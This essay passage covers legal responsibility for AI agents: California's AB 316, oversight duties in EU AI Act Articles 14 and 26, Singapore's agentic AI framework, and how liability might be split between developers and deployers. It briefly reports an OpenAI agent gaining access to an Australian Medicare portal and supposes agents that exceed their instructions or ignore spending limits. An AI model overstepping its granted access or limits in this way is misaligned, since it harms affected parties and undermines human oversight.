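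The law removes only the defence that the AI acted autonomously. A defendant can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and others' share of the fault, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* therefore calls the prohibition narrow.

Suppose an agent gives away a customer's private address, and the customer sues in California. The company that used the agent can't defend itself by saying that the agent acted autonomously, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen the disclosure or that the model's developer was partly at fault. The customer still has to prove her case, usually by showing that the company didn't take ordinary care. California law already required that care, as the state's Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of the bill that ruled out the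 autonomy defense.

The argument about foreseeability may become the most important in practice. Because agents do unexpected things, a company could say that it didn't foresee a particular action. A court could answer that it was foreseeable that an agent would do something unexpected. AB 316 doesn't settle how specific the foresight has to be.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which supplies an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it in operation, with measures that fit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The detailed wording, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires that overseers be able to interpret the system's output, override it and stop the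 system safely, for example with a stop button. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk under the Act. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities.

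These duties nearly meet the test of time, information and power. Authority covers the power to stop the system, and the design rules should help people understand what it is doing. Time isn't on the list, although "support" could reasonably include it. The deployer can still organise its own staff as it chooses, and Article 26 doesn't limit how many systems one person may oversee.

A job title doesn't prove that someone meets these requirements. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies often point to an organisation chart and assume it is enough. A chart can show that the accounts manager is in charge of the agents, but not that she has been trained or can turn them off.

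Legal responsibility for automation bias is also hard to assign. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act divides this responsibility unevenly between providers and deployers, and that its focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes. A provider can display a warning about over-reliance, for example, but the deployer decides whether a reviewer has 40 cases a day or 1,000.

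Both articles apply only to high-risk systems. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on what a company uses it for, and acting autonomously isn't enough to make it so. An agent that ranks job applicants is probably high-risk, while one that answers employees' general questions probably isn't. The invoice team pays companies for goods, which is not among the Act's high-risk uses, so the accounts manager would probably have no duties under Article 26. Other laws, such as contract and data protection law, would still apply.

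The high-risk duties aren't in force yet. Many were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union adopted an amending law in July that delayed them. Articles 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then will generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

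That exception could matter for agents, whose models and tools change often. A company that replaces the model behind its recruitment agent in 2028 would need legal advice on whether it had changed the design significantly or made a routine update.

### OpenAI's late notice to Australia

Responsibility also includes telling people outside the company. One of OpenAI's agents had access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI notified Australia late.

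The access and the delay are separate failures. People can argue about whether the agent, its instructions or its surroundings caused the access, but an agent doesn't decide when its company contacts a government. The delay also causes its own harm, because whoever runs a portal can't look for damage or fix the weakness until they know about it.

The notice rule in Article 26 would not fully solve this, even for a high-risk system in Europe. It requires a deployer to tell the provider, and the importer or distributor, before or along with the authorities. A laboratory that runs its own agent is both provider and deployer, so it does not have to tell another company first. The rule also does not require the deployer to tell the owner of the system that the agent entered.

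After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set 30-minute deadlines for alerting its own staff to alarms. A company also needs a deadline for notifying outsiders and a named person who can send the notice before the investigation is finished. For the invoice team, that could mean a same-day warning to a supplier that its bank details may have leaked, even if nobody yet knows how.

### Singapore's guidance

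Singapore launched its framework for agents on 22 January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) calls it the first in the world specifically for AI agents that plan, reason and act autonomously. The framework has four parts: limiting risks before deployment, making humans meaningfully accountable, using technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

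The framework gives more practical guidance than most laws on who should do what. Under it, leaders set the permitted uses, product teams build and test the agents, security teams protect them, and users follow the policies and report problems. It also recommends blocking an action by default when the person who should approve it can't be reached.

IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need a person's approval, but elsewhere it describes an arrangement in which a person approves only payments above a set amount. The invoice team's $5,000 limit fits that arrangement, and it is up to the company to decide whether $5,000 is the right amount.

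Ignoring the framework is not in itself illegal. In May 2026, the member of parliament Sylvia Lim asked what would lead the government to turn it into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) replied that the framework was guidance and did not say what would prompt such a change. The ministry said that uses and safeguards were still evolving, and that it would keep watching how different sectors deploy agents.

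Guidance can still have an indirect legal effect. If an agent causes harm, a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care might consider what published guidance recommended. A company that followed the guidance will at least have records to show the court.

### Agents from several organisations

Suppose a supplier's agent sends a company an invoice, gets no confirmation that it was received, and sends it again under a new number. The company's agents find that the new invoice number hasn't been paid and the amount matches an open purchase order, so they pay both invoices. Each agent followed its instructions, and each company's own tests might have found nothing wrong.

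Reid and colleagues explain why responsibility for such failures is hard to assign. They divide deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can change the whole system. Under federated governance, several organisations follow agreed rules, but none can change another's agents. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

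The accounts manager could fix the original double payment because her company controlled all the agents and could get the payment software changed. To prevent this new one, she needs an agreement with the supplier, such as a rule that a repeated invoice must keep its number. If the other agent belongs to a stranger on the open internet, she may have nobody to make an agreement with.

It can also be hard to tell who an agent is acting for. IMDA notes that today's systems for checking identity are usually designed for a single individual, and work poorly when an agent acts for several people or creates further agents. For example, an invoice might pass from a supplier's agent to a collection agency's agent and then to an agent that exists for ten minutes, and a trace can show which program sent the last message without showing which company authorised it.

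Tomašev and colleagues warn that small misunderstandings can also spread quickly along a chain of agents, because agents rarely question a request. They want agents to challenge an ambiguous request or ask a person to step in, even when the request seems technically safe, though too many questions would fill the approval queues.

Existing law gives only partial answers. *Moffatt* rests on the chatbot being part of Air Canada's own website, so it doesn't settle who is responsible when a customer's agent gets bad information from an airline's agent and passes it on. Under AB 316, each company can still argue that another was at fault, so a person who was harmed may have to work out in court how each company contributed, and each company may hold only part of the trace.

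Reid and colleagues try to identify who can act on each risk, and which risks nobody can act on. Those gaps matter most for responsibility, because contracts help only the people who have signed them. If two companies' agents interact in a way that harms a third person, that person has no contract with either company.

### Deployers or developers?

There are good reasons to hold deployers responsible first. A deployer chooses the task, gives the agent its permissions and benefits from the work. It also knows things the developer can't know, such as which supplier always sends two deliveries on one invoice. The person harmed usually knows who the deployer is. Moffatt, for example, dealt with Air Canada and had no reason to know who had built its chatbot.

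Responsibility also gives deployers a reason to be careful. If the developer had to pay for every mistake, the accounts manager's company could save money by dropping its audit and raising the approval limit. A developer that sells a general-purpose model can't foresee every such decision, so it might raise prices or ban many useful applications.

Developers know more than deployers about how a model behaves, and only developers can change its training. A fault in a model can affect thousands of deployers, and one repair by the developer may help them all. Many deployers are small companies that can't test a model thoroughly or negotiate the contract. IMDA acknowledges that agents from outside suppliers can be hard to observe and control.

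A developer with no liability could also sell agents that often exceed their instructions and leave its customers to pay for the damage. It could make the stop button hard to find and then blame users for not pressing it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act would require providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them, but most business agents will not be classed as high-risk.

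One way to choose is to hold responsible whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. For the double payment, that was probably the company or its software vendor, because a simple check for pending payments would have been enough. If a model update makes agents ignore spending limits at many companies, the developer is probably responsible. This approach is harder to apply when more than one party could have acted, and working out afterwards who could have done what can be expensive.

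AB 316 covers those who developed, modified or used the AI, so it doesn't choose between the developer and the deployer. A reasonable arrangement would let the person harmed claim compensation from the deployer, which could then recover from the developer the share for harm the model caused. People who were harmed wouldn't have to work out which company was at fault, and the developer would still have a financial reason to prevent harm.

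The deployer's right to recover losses from the developer may be worth little. The invoice team spends $200 a day on computing, or about $50,000 over a year of 250 working days. Suppose a faulty model update causes losses of $500,000, and the contract limits the developer's liability to a year's fees. If the whole computing bill goes to the developer, the deployer can recover at most $50,000 and will bear at least $450,000 itself, even if no test it could afford would have revealed the fault.
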